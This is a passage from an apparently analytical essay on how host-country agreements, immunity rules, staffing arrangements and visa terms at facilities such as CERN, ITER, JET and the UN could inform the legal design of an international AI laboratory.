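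CERN's rules on police entry in an emergency mostly deal with the French-Swiss border, which crosses its site. If someone commits an offence on the Swiss part and runs to the French part, in urgent cases Swiss police may follow, arrest the suspect and seize evidence. They must hand the suspect and the evidence to French officers, who can hold the suspect for 48 hours while waiting for a request linked to extradition. The police may use weapons only in self-defence, and they must respect the rights each host has granted CERN.

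The Swiss agreement does not presume the director-general's consent to entry, even in a fire. CERN and its hosts have agreed separately that ambulance and fire crews may cross the border within the site at the director-general's request, or on their own initiative where the two governments' commitments to CERN allow it. The United Nations' *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* also provides for staff of all three parties to help each other in emergencies. These separate arrangements are more cumbersome than a presumption of consent, but they give the police no pretext for entering.

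### Utilities and local law

CERN's 1955 agreement with Switzerland has no clause on electricity or water. It does require Switzerland to treat CERN's post, telegrams and telephone calls at least as favourably as those of other international bodies in the country, because diplomats at the time worried about communications. ITER's founders protected their facility better by obliging Euratom to provide the site's services. An AI laboratory would be badly exposed without such a clause, because a government barred from entering the building could still stop the work by having the grid operator disconnect it, without breaching any article on inviolability.

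The wording of the clause on local law determines what the host and the laboratory each have to prove. France's 1977 agreement with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) applies French legislation to the laboratory's activities in France unless that agreement or EMBL's founding treaty provides otherwise (Journal officiel, 1977). The laboratory must therefore find an exception whenever it wants to depart from French law. At CERN, each host's law also applies on its own side of the border, but CERN's 1972 agreement with France adds a right to make internal rules for the whole site. Gröniger-Voss explained that CERN had its own safety rules and that national procedures did not apply directly, although CERN respected the hosts' standards in practice. ITER, by contrast, must obey French nuclear safety law.

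Having two hosts can also mean two sets of rules for the same job. At CERN, a contractor maintaining cables on both sides of the border could face Swiss rules on working hours in one building and French ones in the next. Since January 2014, contracts that span the border have followed the employment rules of the country where most of the work will be done. The hosts let CERN decide which country that is before it invites bids, using agreed criteria such as the number of workstations or installations on each side. The choice then holds until the contract ends.

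### Disputes and termination

If direct talks fail, either CERN or Switzerland can take a disagreement about their 1955 agreement to a three-member tribunal. Each side names one member, and those two choose the president. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses. The agreement provides no remedy if a side refuses to name its member, so a host could try to stall this way. European XFEL's convention does provide one for disputes between its governments. If one government has not named an arbitrator within two months, the other can ask the president of an international court to name one.

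France and Switzerland, CERN's hosts, can each end their agreement with CERN on two years' notice, though Switzerland can do so only after talks on a revision have failed. Replacing a laboratory could take much longer. CERN expected its second laboratory to take eight years to build and to cost 1,150 million Swiss francs. If France had given notice when the work finished, CERN would have lost its legal protection there about six years before it could have completed a replacement elsewhere. CERN can also give two years' notice, but it would have to move its facilities whichever side ended the agreement. The clause has done no visible harm, and the agreement with Switzerland has lasted for 71 years.

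European XFEL's rules make leaving harder for every member country, including Germany, the host. A government must give three years' notice, and it can leave only on 31 December 2026 or at the end of a later five-year period. Before it leaves, all the governments must agree on its share of the dismantling costs and on compensation for losses. A host that wanted to use withdrawal as a threat would therefore first have to negotiate these terms with the other governments.

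### The meaning of "official activities"

Tax clauses have caused some of the longest arguments over host agreements. EMBL has its headquarters in Heidelberg under a 1974 agreement with Germany, and the two disagreed about which customs duties and taxes EMBL had to pay. The exemption depended on the phrase "official activities". An arbitral tribunal decided the dispute in 1990.

In the *European Molecular Biology Laboratory Arbitration* (1997), the tribunal considered two meanings of "official activities". The narrow meaning covered only activities directly connected to the laboratory's specific purposes, and the broad one covered all activities that tended to promote those purposes. The founding agreement in EMBL (2020) lists advanced teaching among the purposes, so a course for visiting biologists would count under either meaning. If the laboratory also sold those visitors meals and rented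 them rooms, the tax office could treat this as ordinary catering under the narrow meaning. Under the broad meaning, the tax exemption would cover the meals and rooms because they support the course.

The money in such a case may be small, but the choice of meaning also determines who judges what the laboratory needs. A narrow test lets the host's officials review the organisation's work and decide what is essential and what is only useful, while a broad test lets the director-general bring almost anything under the exemption by explaining how it helps research.

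The parties also disagreed about whether customary international law or only the agreements that set up the laboratory determined its privileges, and the tribunal had to consider this question. If custom counts, an organisation can claim protection that its negotiators forgot to write down; otherwise, every omission favours the host. The same question arose over the director-general, who might have had all the privileges of a diplomat or only those that the headquarters agreement allowed.

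Pintat describes a similar dispute between CERN and France. The 1972 agreement exempted CERN from "direct taxes", but the two sides disagreed about whether it had to pay registration duties when it bought property. In 1983 the French tax service wrote that CERN's pension fund was exempt. It reversed this position in 1991, after the fund had become a separate legal person. In 1997 an international tribunal ruled that the fund was part of CERN, and the tax service replied that CERN was exempt only from direct taxes, without mentioning registration duties. CERN held that France could not withdraw the 1983 letter on its own, and made sixteen purchases without paying the duties. In 2008 it bought two buildings in Paris and left €1.2 million in duties unpaid.

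The settlement of April 2013 let both sides claim to have been right. CERN paid the duties on the Paris buildings, and France gave it a contribution to offset them. France also agreed to exempt property that CERN uses as "official premises" in future, and this time the parties defined the term. The definition covers premises used for administrative, scientific and technical work and excludes those used for catering, accommodation and childcare. France gave up some revenue partly to protect its reputation as a host of international organisations.

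Some of an AI laboratory's activities would be harder to classify than a canteen. The laboratory might rent out spare computing time, sell access to a model or train a system for one member's health service, and the host could argue that any of these was a business outside the laboratory's official activities. If the host won that argument over tax, it could use the same argument over licensing or inspection. The founders should list the activities they expect and let an arbitrator decide whether any others count as official.

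## Deciding how far courts can reach the organisation

Arbitrators can settle a dispute between an organisation and its host, but an employee, a supplier or a neighbour usually cannot take a complaint to them. These people would normally sue in the host country's courts. Founders limit such lawsuits by granting the organisation immunity, and the scope of that immunity determines how much influence the host's judges have over its work.

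### Why states grant immunity

If the host's courts could order a laboratory to reinstate a dismissed manager, or freeze its bank account until it paid a local builder, one member's law would decide the matter for every country that funds the laboratory. This could happen even if the judges acted in good faith. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights called immunity an essential way to keep an organisation free from "unilateral interference by individual governments". Pasquet (2021), in *Litigating the Immunities of International Organizations in Europe*, adds that immunity keeps members equal, because a host whose courts could judge the organisation would have more say over its policy than the other members.

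Bargaining also affects how much immunity an organisation receives. Riedl (2020), in *Western European Union v Siedler*, points out that several countries may compete to host a prestigious organisation, and that once one host has granted an immunity, the next can hardly offer less. Some organisations therefore probably have more protection than their work requires.

### Suit, enforcement and staff

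Immunity from suit stops a court from hearing a claim against the organisation. Immunity from enforcement stops officials from seizing its money or property to satisfy a judgment. Staff also have their own immunity, which usually covers what they do in their official role.

An organisation can waive its immunity in a particular case, but waiving one kind of immunity does not necessarily waive the others. Under the agreement between Austria and OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation in Vienna, no waiver can extend to enforcement. A supplier that persuaded OPEC to let a court hear its claim could win and still be unable to seize money from OPEC's bank account.

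A Georgian case shows that a judgment may achieve little if nobody enforces it. The Tbilisi office of the OSCE, a European security organisation, ended a woman's contract after she took maternity leave. Georgian courts ruled that they could hear her case and applied Georgian labour law, but the foreign ministry intervened and nobody enforced the judgment. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of her rights because she could have used the OSCE's internal appeals, according to the court's survey of employment cases (2025).

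Personal immunity exists for the organisation's benefit, so the organisation decides whether to waive it. If a European Space Agency (ESA) employee wants to sue a colleague and the director-general refuses to waive the colleague's immunity, the employee can take the dispute to the agency's Appeals Board.

Founders also have to decide who can waive the organisation's own immunity. OPEC's statute gives this power to its secretary-general, ESA's treaty gives it to the Council of member states, and ITER's draft treaty required a unanimous vote. ESA's Council must waive immunity if relying on it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. But the Council itself decides whether these conditions are met, so a claimant can do little if it refuses.

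### Thirteen years in Darmstadt

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, started work at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany, in 1977. They stayed for thirteen years without an employment contract with the agency. A British firm employed them at first, and a Dublin company took over their contracts in 1979. From 1982 they supplied their services to that company through their own small firms, based first in Manchester and later in Jersey. In October 1990 the Dublin company told them the arrangement would end on 31 December.

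German law requires a business that hires out workers to have a permit. If it has none, the law treats the workers as employees of whoever uses their labour. Waite and Kennedy argued that this made them ESA employees, so the Dublin company could not end their jobs. ESA claimed immunity, and in April 1991 the Darmstadt labour court dismissed the case without deciding who employed them.

Waite and Kennedy also relied on a clause in the 1967 agreement for the Darmstadt centre, which let German courts hear disputes with staff who had no access to the organisation's Appeals Board. The first two courts held that the clause had bound only ESA's predecessor. In 1993 the Federal Labour Court left that question open and held that the clause did not apply to people employed by another firm. To use the clause, the two men would first have had to prove that they were ESA staff, which was what they wanted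 a court to decide. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take the case in 1994.

Asking for a waiver did not help either. The British authorities did not reply to their request for support, and the German foreign ministry referred them to ESA's Appeals Board. ESA's Council decided in December 1992 not to waive the agency's immunity.

They then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, and had to bring the case against Germany because ESA is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 of the Convention entitles people to have a court decide their civil claims. States may limit that right if the limit has a legitimate aim, is proportionate to it and leaves the essence of the right intact. The judges held that a "material factor" in judging ESA's immunity was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights.

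The judges ruled unanimously against Waite and Kennedy, mainly because they had not tried ESA's Appeals Board, which was independent of the agency and could decide whether they counted as staff. The judges added that temporary workers could in principle seek damages from the firms that had hired them out. The judges also held that the Convention did not force an international organisation to accept lawsuits based on national employment law.

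The first of these reasons is the weakest, since nobody knew whether the Appeals Board would have accepted the two men as staff. Suing the hiring firms was more realistic. In the companion case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Beer and Regan v. Germany* (1999), one contractor at the same centre obtained 305,000 marks from his firm for losing his job, and another obtained 22,000. But the hiring firm makes these payments, so they put little pressure on the organisation to treat contractors better.

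Germany won, but under the judgment a host country may itself breach the Convention if its courts grant immunity to an organisation that offers its staff no fair remedy. This gives host countries a reason to care how an organisation handles disputes with its staff.

### Courts that refused immunity

In *Siedler v Western European Union*, Belgian judges considered how good an organisation's internal remedy was, as well as whether it had one. The Western European Union, a defence alliance with offices in Brussels, dismissed Ms Siedler in 2000, and its internal appeals commission awarded her less severance pay than Belgian law would have provided. She sued, and a Brussels labour tribunal awarded her more.

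The Brussels labour appeal court rejected the alliance's claim to immunity in 2003. According to Pasquet, the judges faulted the commission because a committee of governments appointed its members for only two years, a complainant could not object to any of them, and the rules did not provide for public hearings, published decisions or enforcement. Belgium's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the refusal of immunity in December 2009, emphasising the short terms and the method of appointment.

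According to Riedl, Siedler gained no extra money because the Court of Cassation held that the alliance's own staff rules governed her severance pay. A host's court can therefore take a case away from an organisation's internal tribunal and still apply the organisation's rules. The alliance was also close to dissolution by 2009, so refusing it immunity carried little political risk.

The Austrian Constitutional Court (2022) went further in a case against OPEC. A former employee had sued over his dismissal, and the Vienna labour court had rejected the claim because of OPEC's immunity. He argued that staff could only complain internally to the secretary-general, who had dismissed him. The Constitutional Court held the immunity clause unconstitutional because OPEC's agreement with Austria did not guarantee staff a suitable way to settle disputes. It also found no rule of customary international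 law obliging Austria, which is not a member of OPEC, to grant immunity without such a remedy.

The ruling also struck down the clause that made OPEC's headquarters inviolable. That clause prevented anyone from delivering court papers there without OPEC's consent, and the judges considered it inseparable from the immunity clause. Losing such a clause would be far more serious for an AI laboratory than losing an employment case, because the clause might be what keeps the host's police away from the machines that hold its model weights. A lawsuit by a single dismissed employee could put that protection at risk.

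The court gave Austria and OPEC until 30 September 2024 to replace the clauses, although the ruling applied to the employee's case immediately. OPEC's governors created an Appeals Committee four weeks after the judgment, according to the Austrian Parliament. A protocol published by the Austrian Parliament (2024) makes the decisions of OPEC's new dispute mechanism final and binding. OPEC had already promised a mechanism in its statute in 2020, so the judges may only have sped up a reform already under way. Even so, the host country's court obtained a change in the internal rules of an organisation that the country does not belong to.

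### Limits on the test

The Strasbourg court has been more lenient towards organisations than the Belgian and Austrian judges. None of the immunity cases in its 2025 survey of employment disputes ended with a finding against the host country. In 2015 it considered the case of a disabled man whom the European Patent Office had refused to hire as an examiner. As an outside candidate he could not use the office's internal appeals, but the office had offered him arbitration, and the court considered that sufficient. In 2023 the court also accepted the Council of Europe's own staff tribunal, although under its rules complainants had no right to ask for a judge to be removed from a case.

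The most important limit comes from a 2013 decision in which the European Court of Human Rights held that the lack of an alternative remedy did not automatically make immunity unlawful. Relatives of people killed in the Srebrenica massacre had wanted Dutch courts to hear their claims against the United Nations, and they had no other remedy against it. The case concerned peacekeeping under the authority of the UN Security Council, which is very different from running a laboratory. Even so, a Dutch appeal court relied on the decision in 2019 when it granted immunity to two NATO bodies in a dispute over fuel contracts, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the result in 2021.

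How strict the test is remains unsettled. The Administrative Tribunal of the Council of Europe's *The right to a fair trial before international administrative tribunals* (2025) summarises a speech by Mykola Gnatovskyy, a Strasbourg judge. According to the summary, immunity is permissible "only if" reasonable alternatives exist. This is stricter than the 1999 wording, which treated such alternatives as a "material factor", and is hard to reconcile with the Srebrenica decision.

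Pasquet observes that European courts have examined internal remedies most strictly when the organisation was small and the dispute was about employment. Judges in Brussels were much more deferential in a case about NATO's bombing of Libya. A frontier AI laboratory would probably have enough political weight to receive similar deference, at least in cases involving security.

American courts limit immunity on other grounds. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that the main American statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have. That immunity generally does not cover commercial activity. An AI laboratory that bought chips from an American company could therefore be sued in American courts over the contract, unless a treaty with the United States gave it fuller protection.

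### A dismissed safety researcher

Suppose an international AI laboratory in a European country dismisses a safety researcher who refused to approve a new model. She sues in that country's labour court for reinstatement and €150,000 in lost pay. The laboratory claims immunity, and its council refuses to waive it.

The judge would first check whether the host agreement grants the laboratory immunity in employment disputes. If it does, the judge would almost certainly find that the immunity has a legitimate aim, because it protects the laboratory from interference by one government. The case would then depend on whether the researcher has a reasonable alternative to the host's court.

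| | Weak internal remedies | Strong internal remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The director-general who dismissed her, after hearing a staff panel | Three outside judges, each serving one seven-year term |
| Who can complain | Current staff | Current and former staff, contractors and rejected candidates |
| Procedure | No hearing and no written reasons | A hearing and written reasons, with closed sessions for secret evidence |
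| Effect | The director-general may ignore the panel | The decision binds the laboratory |
| Likely ruling on immunity | The court refuses it and hears the claim | The court grants it and dismisses the claim |

With the weak remedies, she has no alternative to the courts because she is no longer on the staff. The director-general would in any case be judging his own decision. A court that followed the Austrian ruling would refuse immunity, but it might still apply the laboratory's staff rules, as the Belgian judges did. If those rules limited compensation to six months' pay, she would receive at most that amount, say €60,000. If the laboratory kept its immunity from enforcement, she would also have to rely on it to pay voluntarily.

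If the laboratory had the strong remedies, the host's court would dismiss her case and she would have to go to the internal judges. She might do better there, since they could order the laboratory to reinstate her, and their order would not depend on the host's bailiffs to enforce it.

The outcome is harder to predict if the laboratory has an appeals board whose members are appointed by governments for two years. Belgian judges rejected such a board in Siedler's case, but the European Court of Human Rights would probably accept one. Founders can easily avoid that uncertainty by giving the board's members longer terms and letting former staff and contractors use it. They could also send staff cases to a court that all the laboratory's members share, as happened with the pay disputes at JET, a European fusion experiment in England.

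None of these routes would necessarily settle whether the model was dangerous. The judges would decide whether the laboratory had treated her lawfully. Even if it had to pay her, it might still be free to release the model.

### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

People outside an organisation find it even harder to get a court to consider a danger. CERN started its Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, in September 2008. Some opponents feared that its collisions could create microscopic black holes, or a hypothetical kind of matter called strangelets, that would destroy the Earth. They sued in several courts, but none of the courts stopped the collider.

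In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho filed suit in Hawaii against CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They argued that American law required an environmental impact statement. The federal district court dismissed the case that September. The judge held that the collider was not a "major federal action" under the environmental law, because the United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and did not control the project. In 2010 an appeal court added that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear of harm and could not blame the American government for a machine it did not control.

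That reasoning would matter to the members of other joint facilities, because a country's courts could consider its role too small to review even if it had paid hundreds of millions. Each non-European member of ITER, for example, pays 9.1% of the construction cost, about the same as the American share of the collider.

Opponents in Europe asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency halt to the collider in August 2008, and it refused without ruling on the physics. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to use its position in CERN to stop the experiments. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of how the collider would cause the disaster she feared. The court held that general distrust of established physics was not enough, and that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from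 explaining how it could happen. In 2012 a German administrative appeal court relied on CERN's safety reports to find that the government had not failed to protect her.

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, examined the problem in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). CERN's immunity keeps it out of its hosts' courts, so opponents must sue governments or funders instead, and those cases can fail for reasons unrelated to the danger. An experiment could therefore put everyone at risk without any judge weighing the evidence. Johnson accepted that judges cannot settle disputes in particle physics, but argued that they can examine the people and institutions behind a safety assessment, for example by asking whether the assessors had a stake in the result. He also noted that physicists had changed their reasons for calling colliders safe as new theories undermined the earlier ones.

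CERN's defenders reply that scientific review and the member states provide the check that courts do not. CERN published safety assessments in 2003 and 2008, and a committee of outside scientists endorsed the second. The main argument in the 2008 assessment was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. The member states could also have stopped the project through CERN's Council, and would have had strong reason to if they believed it endangered their own populations.

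This reply is convincing about the physics but less so about the independence of the review. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 assessment worked at CERN, and the governments on the Council had already spent billions on the machine. Independent reviewers would matter even more for an AI laboratory, because frontier AI systems have no natural equivalent that has existed safely for billions of years. The laboratory's founders could follow ITER, which must obey its host's nuclear safety law despite its immunity, or they could set up a tribunal to hear claims from outsiders. ESA's treaty already allows any member state to take a claim over damage caused by the agency to international arbitration. An AI laboratory's treaty could extend that right to serious risks, so that a member could bring a claim before any damage occurred.

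## Deciding who employs the staff and who may enter

A research facility's founding treaty usually puts the staff under the director's authority. But staff also depend on whoever pays them and whoever will offer them their next job. If that is an institution in the host country, the host may gain influence beyond its votes.

### Three ways to staff a facility

Founders can employ staff directly, borrow them from employers in the member countries (secondment), or have a host-country institution employ them. Seconded staff work for the facility but remain under contract with their home employer.

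| | Direct employment | Secondment | Employment by a host institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives instructions | The director | The director | The director, if the founding texts say so; otherwise the institution |
| Who sets the pay | The organisation | The home employer, sometimes with an allowance from the organisation | The institution, on its national pay scale |
| Who controls the next job | The organisation, until the contract ends | The home employer | The institution |
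| Example | The ITER Organization's own staff | New staff at JET from October 1998 | British staff at JET before then |

Direct employees depend least on any one government and most on the director, because they may have no job to return to if their contracts end. Seconded staff can disagree with the director more safely, but they have reason to avoid offending their home employer. An engineer on loan from a company, for example, would be in a difficult position if the director asked her whether that company's AI model was safe to release.

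### Half pay at JET

The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment at Culham near Oxford, combined two employment systems. Its host was the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), a public research body. Under the 1978 statutes, reprinted in *The Joint European Torus* (Sheffield, 1983), the European Commission paid 80% of the costs, the UKAEA 10% and the other members 10%. Staff whom the UKAEA lent to JET remained UKAEA employees, on UKAEA terms. Staff from the other members received temporary posts with the Commission and a "return ticket", a promise that their home institute would re-employ them afterwards.

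The Commission posts paid about twice as much as the UKAEA posts. In 1992 the British staff earned £15,000 to £25,000 on average, and their continental colleagues £30,000 to £50,000, according to *Scientists in pay dispute win support* (Watts, 1992). The UKAEA replied that its salaries compared well with those of other scientists in Britain. That was a reasonable answer for a national employer, but the British staff were comparing their pay with that of the continental colleagues they worked beside.

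They first took their case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled against them in January 1987. *Ainsworth v Commission and Council* held that JET could treat the two groups differently only if there was an objective justification. The judges found the difference justified because the UKAEA, as host, had responsibilities that no other member had, and because JET was a research project with a limited life. Two months later a minister, Viscount Davidson, defended the system in the House of Lords, pointing out that UKAEA employees had known their terms and had a right to return to the authority (Hansard 1987).

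The judgment left British staff one possible route to a Commission post, which was to find another member willing to sponsor them. In May 1987 JET's management announced that anyone who wanted to change employer must first resign and leave the project. Peter Stott, who had led one of JET's experimental divisions since 1981, tested a later version of this rule. In 1994 he obtained a written offer of re-employment from a Swedish institute and asked to move to a Commission contract. The Commission argued that he would have to give up his post and compete for it with other applicants.

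*Peter Esmond Stott v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), decided by the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, illustrates the effect with two JET employees, one lent by France and one by the UKAEA. If the Belgian member offered to sponsor both, the French employee could accept and keep his post, while the British one would lose his. The court found no justification for this difference and annulled the decision against Stott.

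### Why the courts changed their view

On the same day, 12 December 1996, the Court of First Instance held in *Altmann* that the two-tier system itself was now unlawful. The legal test was still whether the difference in treatment had an objective justification, but the answer changed because JET had changed, as the same court later recounted in *Eagle and Others v Commission* (2004).

JET's planned life of 12 years had grown to more than 21. The UKAEA played a smaller part in running it, because JET now used competitive tenders to buy many services that the authority had once provided. The UKAEA had also stopped objecting to its staff leaving for the Commission. The dispute was disrupting the project, and the recruitment system was not achieving its aims. The host's special role had justified the pay gap in 1987, and that justification weakened as the role shrank. Founders who give a host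 institution special terms would do well to set a date for reviewing them.

The court in *Altmann* awarded the British staff no damages because it did not consider the breach serious enough. In October 1998 the members then amended the statutes so that every member, including the UKAEA, would second new staff on their home terms, with an allowance from JET. This put new staff from every country under the same rules, but their basic pay could still differ depending on their home employer.

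### How the dispute threatened the 1999 extension

The British staff had more success with the European Parliament, whose budget committee in 1994 withheld 59 million ECU (the unit of account before the euro) from the fusion programme until the parties found a solution. The resulting deal offered about 2 million ECU to 235 British staff if they withdrew their petition to the Parliament, according to Europhysics News (1994). That was roughly 8,500 ECU each, less than a year's difference in pay for most of them.

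By 1999 the dispute threatened to close JET. Its mandate was due to end that December, and the members had negotiated a new arrangement to run it until 2002. The UKAEA would operate the machine, and visiting teams from the member countries would carry out the experiments. But JET would have to close if any party refused to sign, according to Physics World's *Dispute threatens JET extension* (1999).

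Several fusion institutes refused to commit to continuing JET until they knew how much the pay claims would cost. They feared that compensation would come out of the EU research budget that also supported their laboratories, even though they were not defendants. According to Physics Today's *JET's Continuation Could Be Stymied by Old Staff Dispute*, the British staff had rejected an offer of €9 million and 25 Commission posts away from JET, and 189 of them were now suing for about €100 million. A UKAEA spokesman said that Germany and Italy "effectively have a veto", because JET could not afford to continue without them.

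In late July a majority of the 217 British staff accepted £16 million, or about £74,000 each on average. Physics World's *British workers at JET accept pay deal* (1999) reports that settling the dispute was a condition of the extension. The deadline therefore gave the staff a strong bargaining position, but it also put them at risk, since many of them would have lost their jobs if JET had closed. About 18% of the British staff had already left over the previous three years.

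### The agency workers

The largest awards went to people who had never worked for the UKAEA. JET also hired engineers, draughtsmen and technicians through outside companies, on contracts of up to a year. These contract workers made up 37% of the workforce in 1986 and 48% in 1998. Two groups of them sued for the pay and pensions that Commission staff had received. *Eagle* had 13 claimants, eight of whom had worked at JET for ten years or more, and *Sanders And Others v Commission (Staff Regulations)* had 95.

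The Court of First Instance decided both cases in October 2004. At a hearing in *Eagle*, the Commission had admitted that the claimants did not differ fundamentally from the official project team. Some contract workers had led teams or departments. The Commission argued that the claimants had no legal relationship with JET, but the judges answered that JET had itself created this situation unlawfully.

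The agency workers obtained damages, unlike the claimants in *Altmann*, because the Commission had broken the statutes themselves. The statutes had required the unequal treatment of UKAEA staff in *Altmann*, but they entitled "other personnel" on the project team to temporary Commission contracts, which the Commission had never offered the agency workers. The Court of First Instance called this "serious misconduct". In July 2007 it awarded the two groups almost £30 million, according to *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007), a note by the claimants' barristers at Monckton Chambers. That is about £275,000 for each of the 108 claimants. Waite and Kennedy had also worked for years through outside firms, but the European Space Agency's immunity kept their claim out of court.

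Another 110 claimants lost in December 2011 because they had waited too long. *Allen and Others v Commission (Appeal)* held that people must claim within a reasonable time even where the rules set no deadline. In 2004 the judges had allowed claims up to five years after each contract was signed or renewed. By that measure, anyone who had last signed before October 1999 was already too late when the first two groups won.

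### Control or cheaper staff

Britain seems to have gained little control over JET by employing its staff. The director had sole authority over the project team, and a council of all the members nominated the senior staff. The first director, Hans-Otto Wüster, was German, and his deputy, Paul-Henri Rebut, was French. In 1996 the judges found that JET promoted people on merit, whoever employed them. The UKAEA could still influence people who expected to return to it, but according to *Gloomy future for EU nuclear fusion project* (Watson, 1997), cuts at the authority had made a return less valuable.

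Most of the savings went to the other funders. If 250 British staff each earned £20,000 less than their colleagues, JET saved about £5 million a year. The joint budget paid all the salaries, so at the original cost shares the Commission saved £4 million of this and the UKAEA only £500,000. Yet Watson reports that the British authorities had insisted on the arrangement. They probably wanted to stop scientists leaving the UKAEA and to protect its pay scale from similar demands by staff elsewhere.

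Britain gained operational control of JET in 2000, when the UKAEA took over running it. A European team under Jérôme Paméla still led the science, according to *Solar, so good, for UK fusion* (Farrar, 1999), and the EU still paid about 88% of the running costs under a contract that expired in 2018, as Physics World reported. The operating contract gave Britain much more control than the employment contracts had, because it put a British institution in charge of the machine.

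### Visas and the United Nations

A host can also influence an organisation by refusing entry to people who work for it or take part in its meetings. The longest record of this comes from the United Nations in New York. Under the 1947 Headquarters Agreement, American authorities may not impede travel by member states' representatives, UN officials or people whom the UN invites on official business. This applies regardless of relations between the United States and the visitor's government. The United States must also issue any visas these people need, free of charge and as promptly as possible.

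When Congress approved the UN headquarters agreement, it added a clause saying that nothing in the agreement weakened the right of the United States to safeguard its own security. The clause also reserved American control over foreigners' entry to any part of the country outside the headquarters district and its immediate vicinity. American governments have relied on this clause to refuse visas on security grounds. In 1988 the UN's legal counsel replied that the agreement gives the host no right to exclude someone it considers a threat. A state also cannot normally use its own legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty.

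In the 1988 dispute, the General Assembly had invited Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, to speak, and the United States refused him a visa, citing his organisation's links to terrorism. The Assembly voted by 154 to 2 to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where he spoke that December. In 2014 the United States refused a visa to Hamid Aboutalebi, Iran's choice as ambassador to the UN, because of his connection with the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Iran eventually sent someone else, so the host had in effect vetoed another member's choice of representative.

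In August 2025 the State Department said it was denying and revoking the visas of Palestinian officials before the General Assembly's annual meeting. The decision affected President Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 others, though not the Palestinian mission already in New York. The department cited national security, but also complained that the Palestinians had brought cases to international courts and sought recognition of a Palestinian state. This makes the refusals especially hard to defend, because a host that excludes people for their government's diplomacy is using its control over entry to influence the organisation's debates. Palestine is a UN observer, not a full member, but the agreement also protects people the UN invites. The Assembly voted by 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to let Abbas speak by video.

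The Headquarters Agreement provides for arbitration, but the UN did not take the United States to arbitration over either Arafat's visa or the refusals of 2025, and instead found ways to hear the speakers without the host's cooperation. A laboratory would find it harder to work around a host that refused entry. Its council could meet in another country or by video, but an engineer often has to be beside the machine. An AI researcher could work from abroad, but only if the laboratory opened its systems to remote access, which would make its model weights easier to steal.

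A host could also change the balance of a laboratory's staff without refusing anyone, by processing visa applications from one country's citizens slowly. The national quotas that ITER's members agreed to would not prevent this, because a quota does not entitle anyone to a visa. A host agreement could set a deadline for visa decisions, such as 30 days, and require written reasons for each refusal. It should cover contractors, visiting inspectors and families as well as employees. The host will probably insist on keeping some right to exclude suspected spies, but the agreement can limit that right to named individuals and rule out bans on whole nationalities.

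### Staff who report dangers

Employment terms also affect whether staff can safely report a danger. Michel Claessens, ITER's head of communications from 2011 to 2015, alleges in his report *ITER* (2021, expanded 2022) that the organisation silenced or dismissed people who spoke openly about its problems. Bernard Bigot, the new director-general, ended Claessens's contract 23 days after taking office, and Claessens says that none of the four grounds in the staff regulations applied. He also describes a nuclear expert who learned of her dismissal from a monthly list of departing staff, days after the publication of a news story for which she had answered questions. Two specialists in beryllium, a toxic metal then planned for the reactor's inner wall, resigned because they thought managers were neglecting the risk to workers.

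Much of this evidence is anonymous, and one item is a Reddit post, but other parts have better support. Claessens cites a letter in which the French nuclear regulator reported falsified welders' certificates, and the regulator stopped the reactor's assembly in January 2022. An international tribunal ruled in 2018 in favour of ITER's former head of personnel, whom the organisation had dismissed. These facts make the safety warnings more credible, but they do not show that managers dismissed people for raising them. Claessens had expected that a new director might replace him, and he later regretted not challenging his dismissal in court.

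According to Claessens, ITER responded partly by refusing to take part in any event that involved him and by twice denying him access to the site in 2021. It conceded one of his points, telling a French newspaper that the whole plant would use more energy than the fusion reaction produced. Under Bigot's successor, Pietro Barabaschi, ITER announced repairs to the vessel sections in November 2022, and in 2024 it replaced beryllium with tungsten in its plans for the inner wall. Those decisions dealt with some of the technical problems but did not address how managers had treated the people who raised them.

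Claessens addressed his report to the European Commission, the European Parliament, the ITER Council, the EU's anti-fraud office and France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights. None of them could deal with all his complaints.

| Complaint | Who could act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty welding or weak radiation shielding | The French nuclear regulator, which could inspect and stop work | Could not reinstate anyone |
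| Unfair dismissal | The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which could award compensation | Could not order technical repairs |
| Misuse of EU money | The EU's anti-fraud office, which could investigate | Could not decide whether the reactor was safe |
| Poor management | The ITER Council, which could replace the director-general | Its members had a stake in the project's reputation |
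| Retaliation against a whistleblower | The Defender of Rights, which could advise and support the person | ITER's immunity limited what French courts could enforce |

The regulator could act on a hazard without deciding whether the person who reported it had been treated fairly. That protects the public better than it protects the employee, who may lose a job long before anyone confirms the warning. Losing a job is especially hard at ITER, because its employees do not qualify for French unemployment benefit, according to Claessens. Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose the right to live in the host country.

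An AI laboratory could reduce these risks by letting staff report dangers to a safety regulator and to every member government without their managers' permission. The host could promise to let anyone who did so keep their residence permit until a tribunal had decided any dispute over their dismissal. Seconded staff would also need their home employers to promise not to punish them when they returned, since the laboratory's own rules could not prevent this.

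## Dividing votes among the host and the funders

A government that wants a shared facility to address a danger or cut its budget usually has to persuade other members of the governing council, and the voting rules determine how many. CERN gives every member state one vote, ITER gives larger contributors more votes, and the satellite organisation Intelsat tied votes to how much each member used its system.

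### One vote each at CERN

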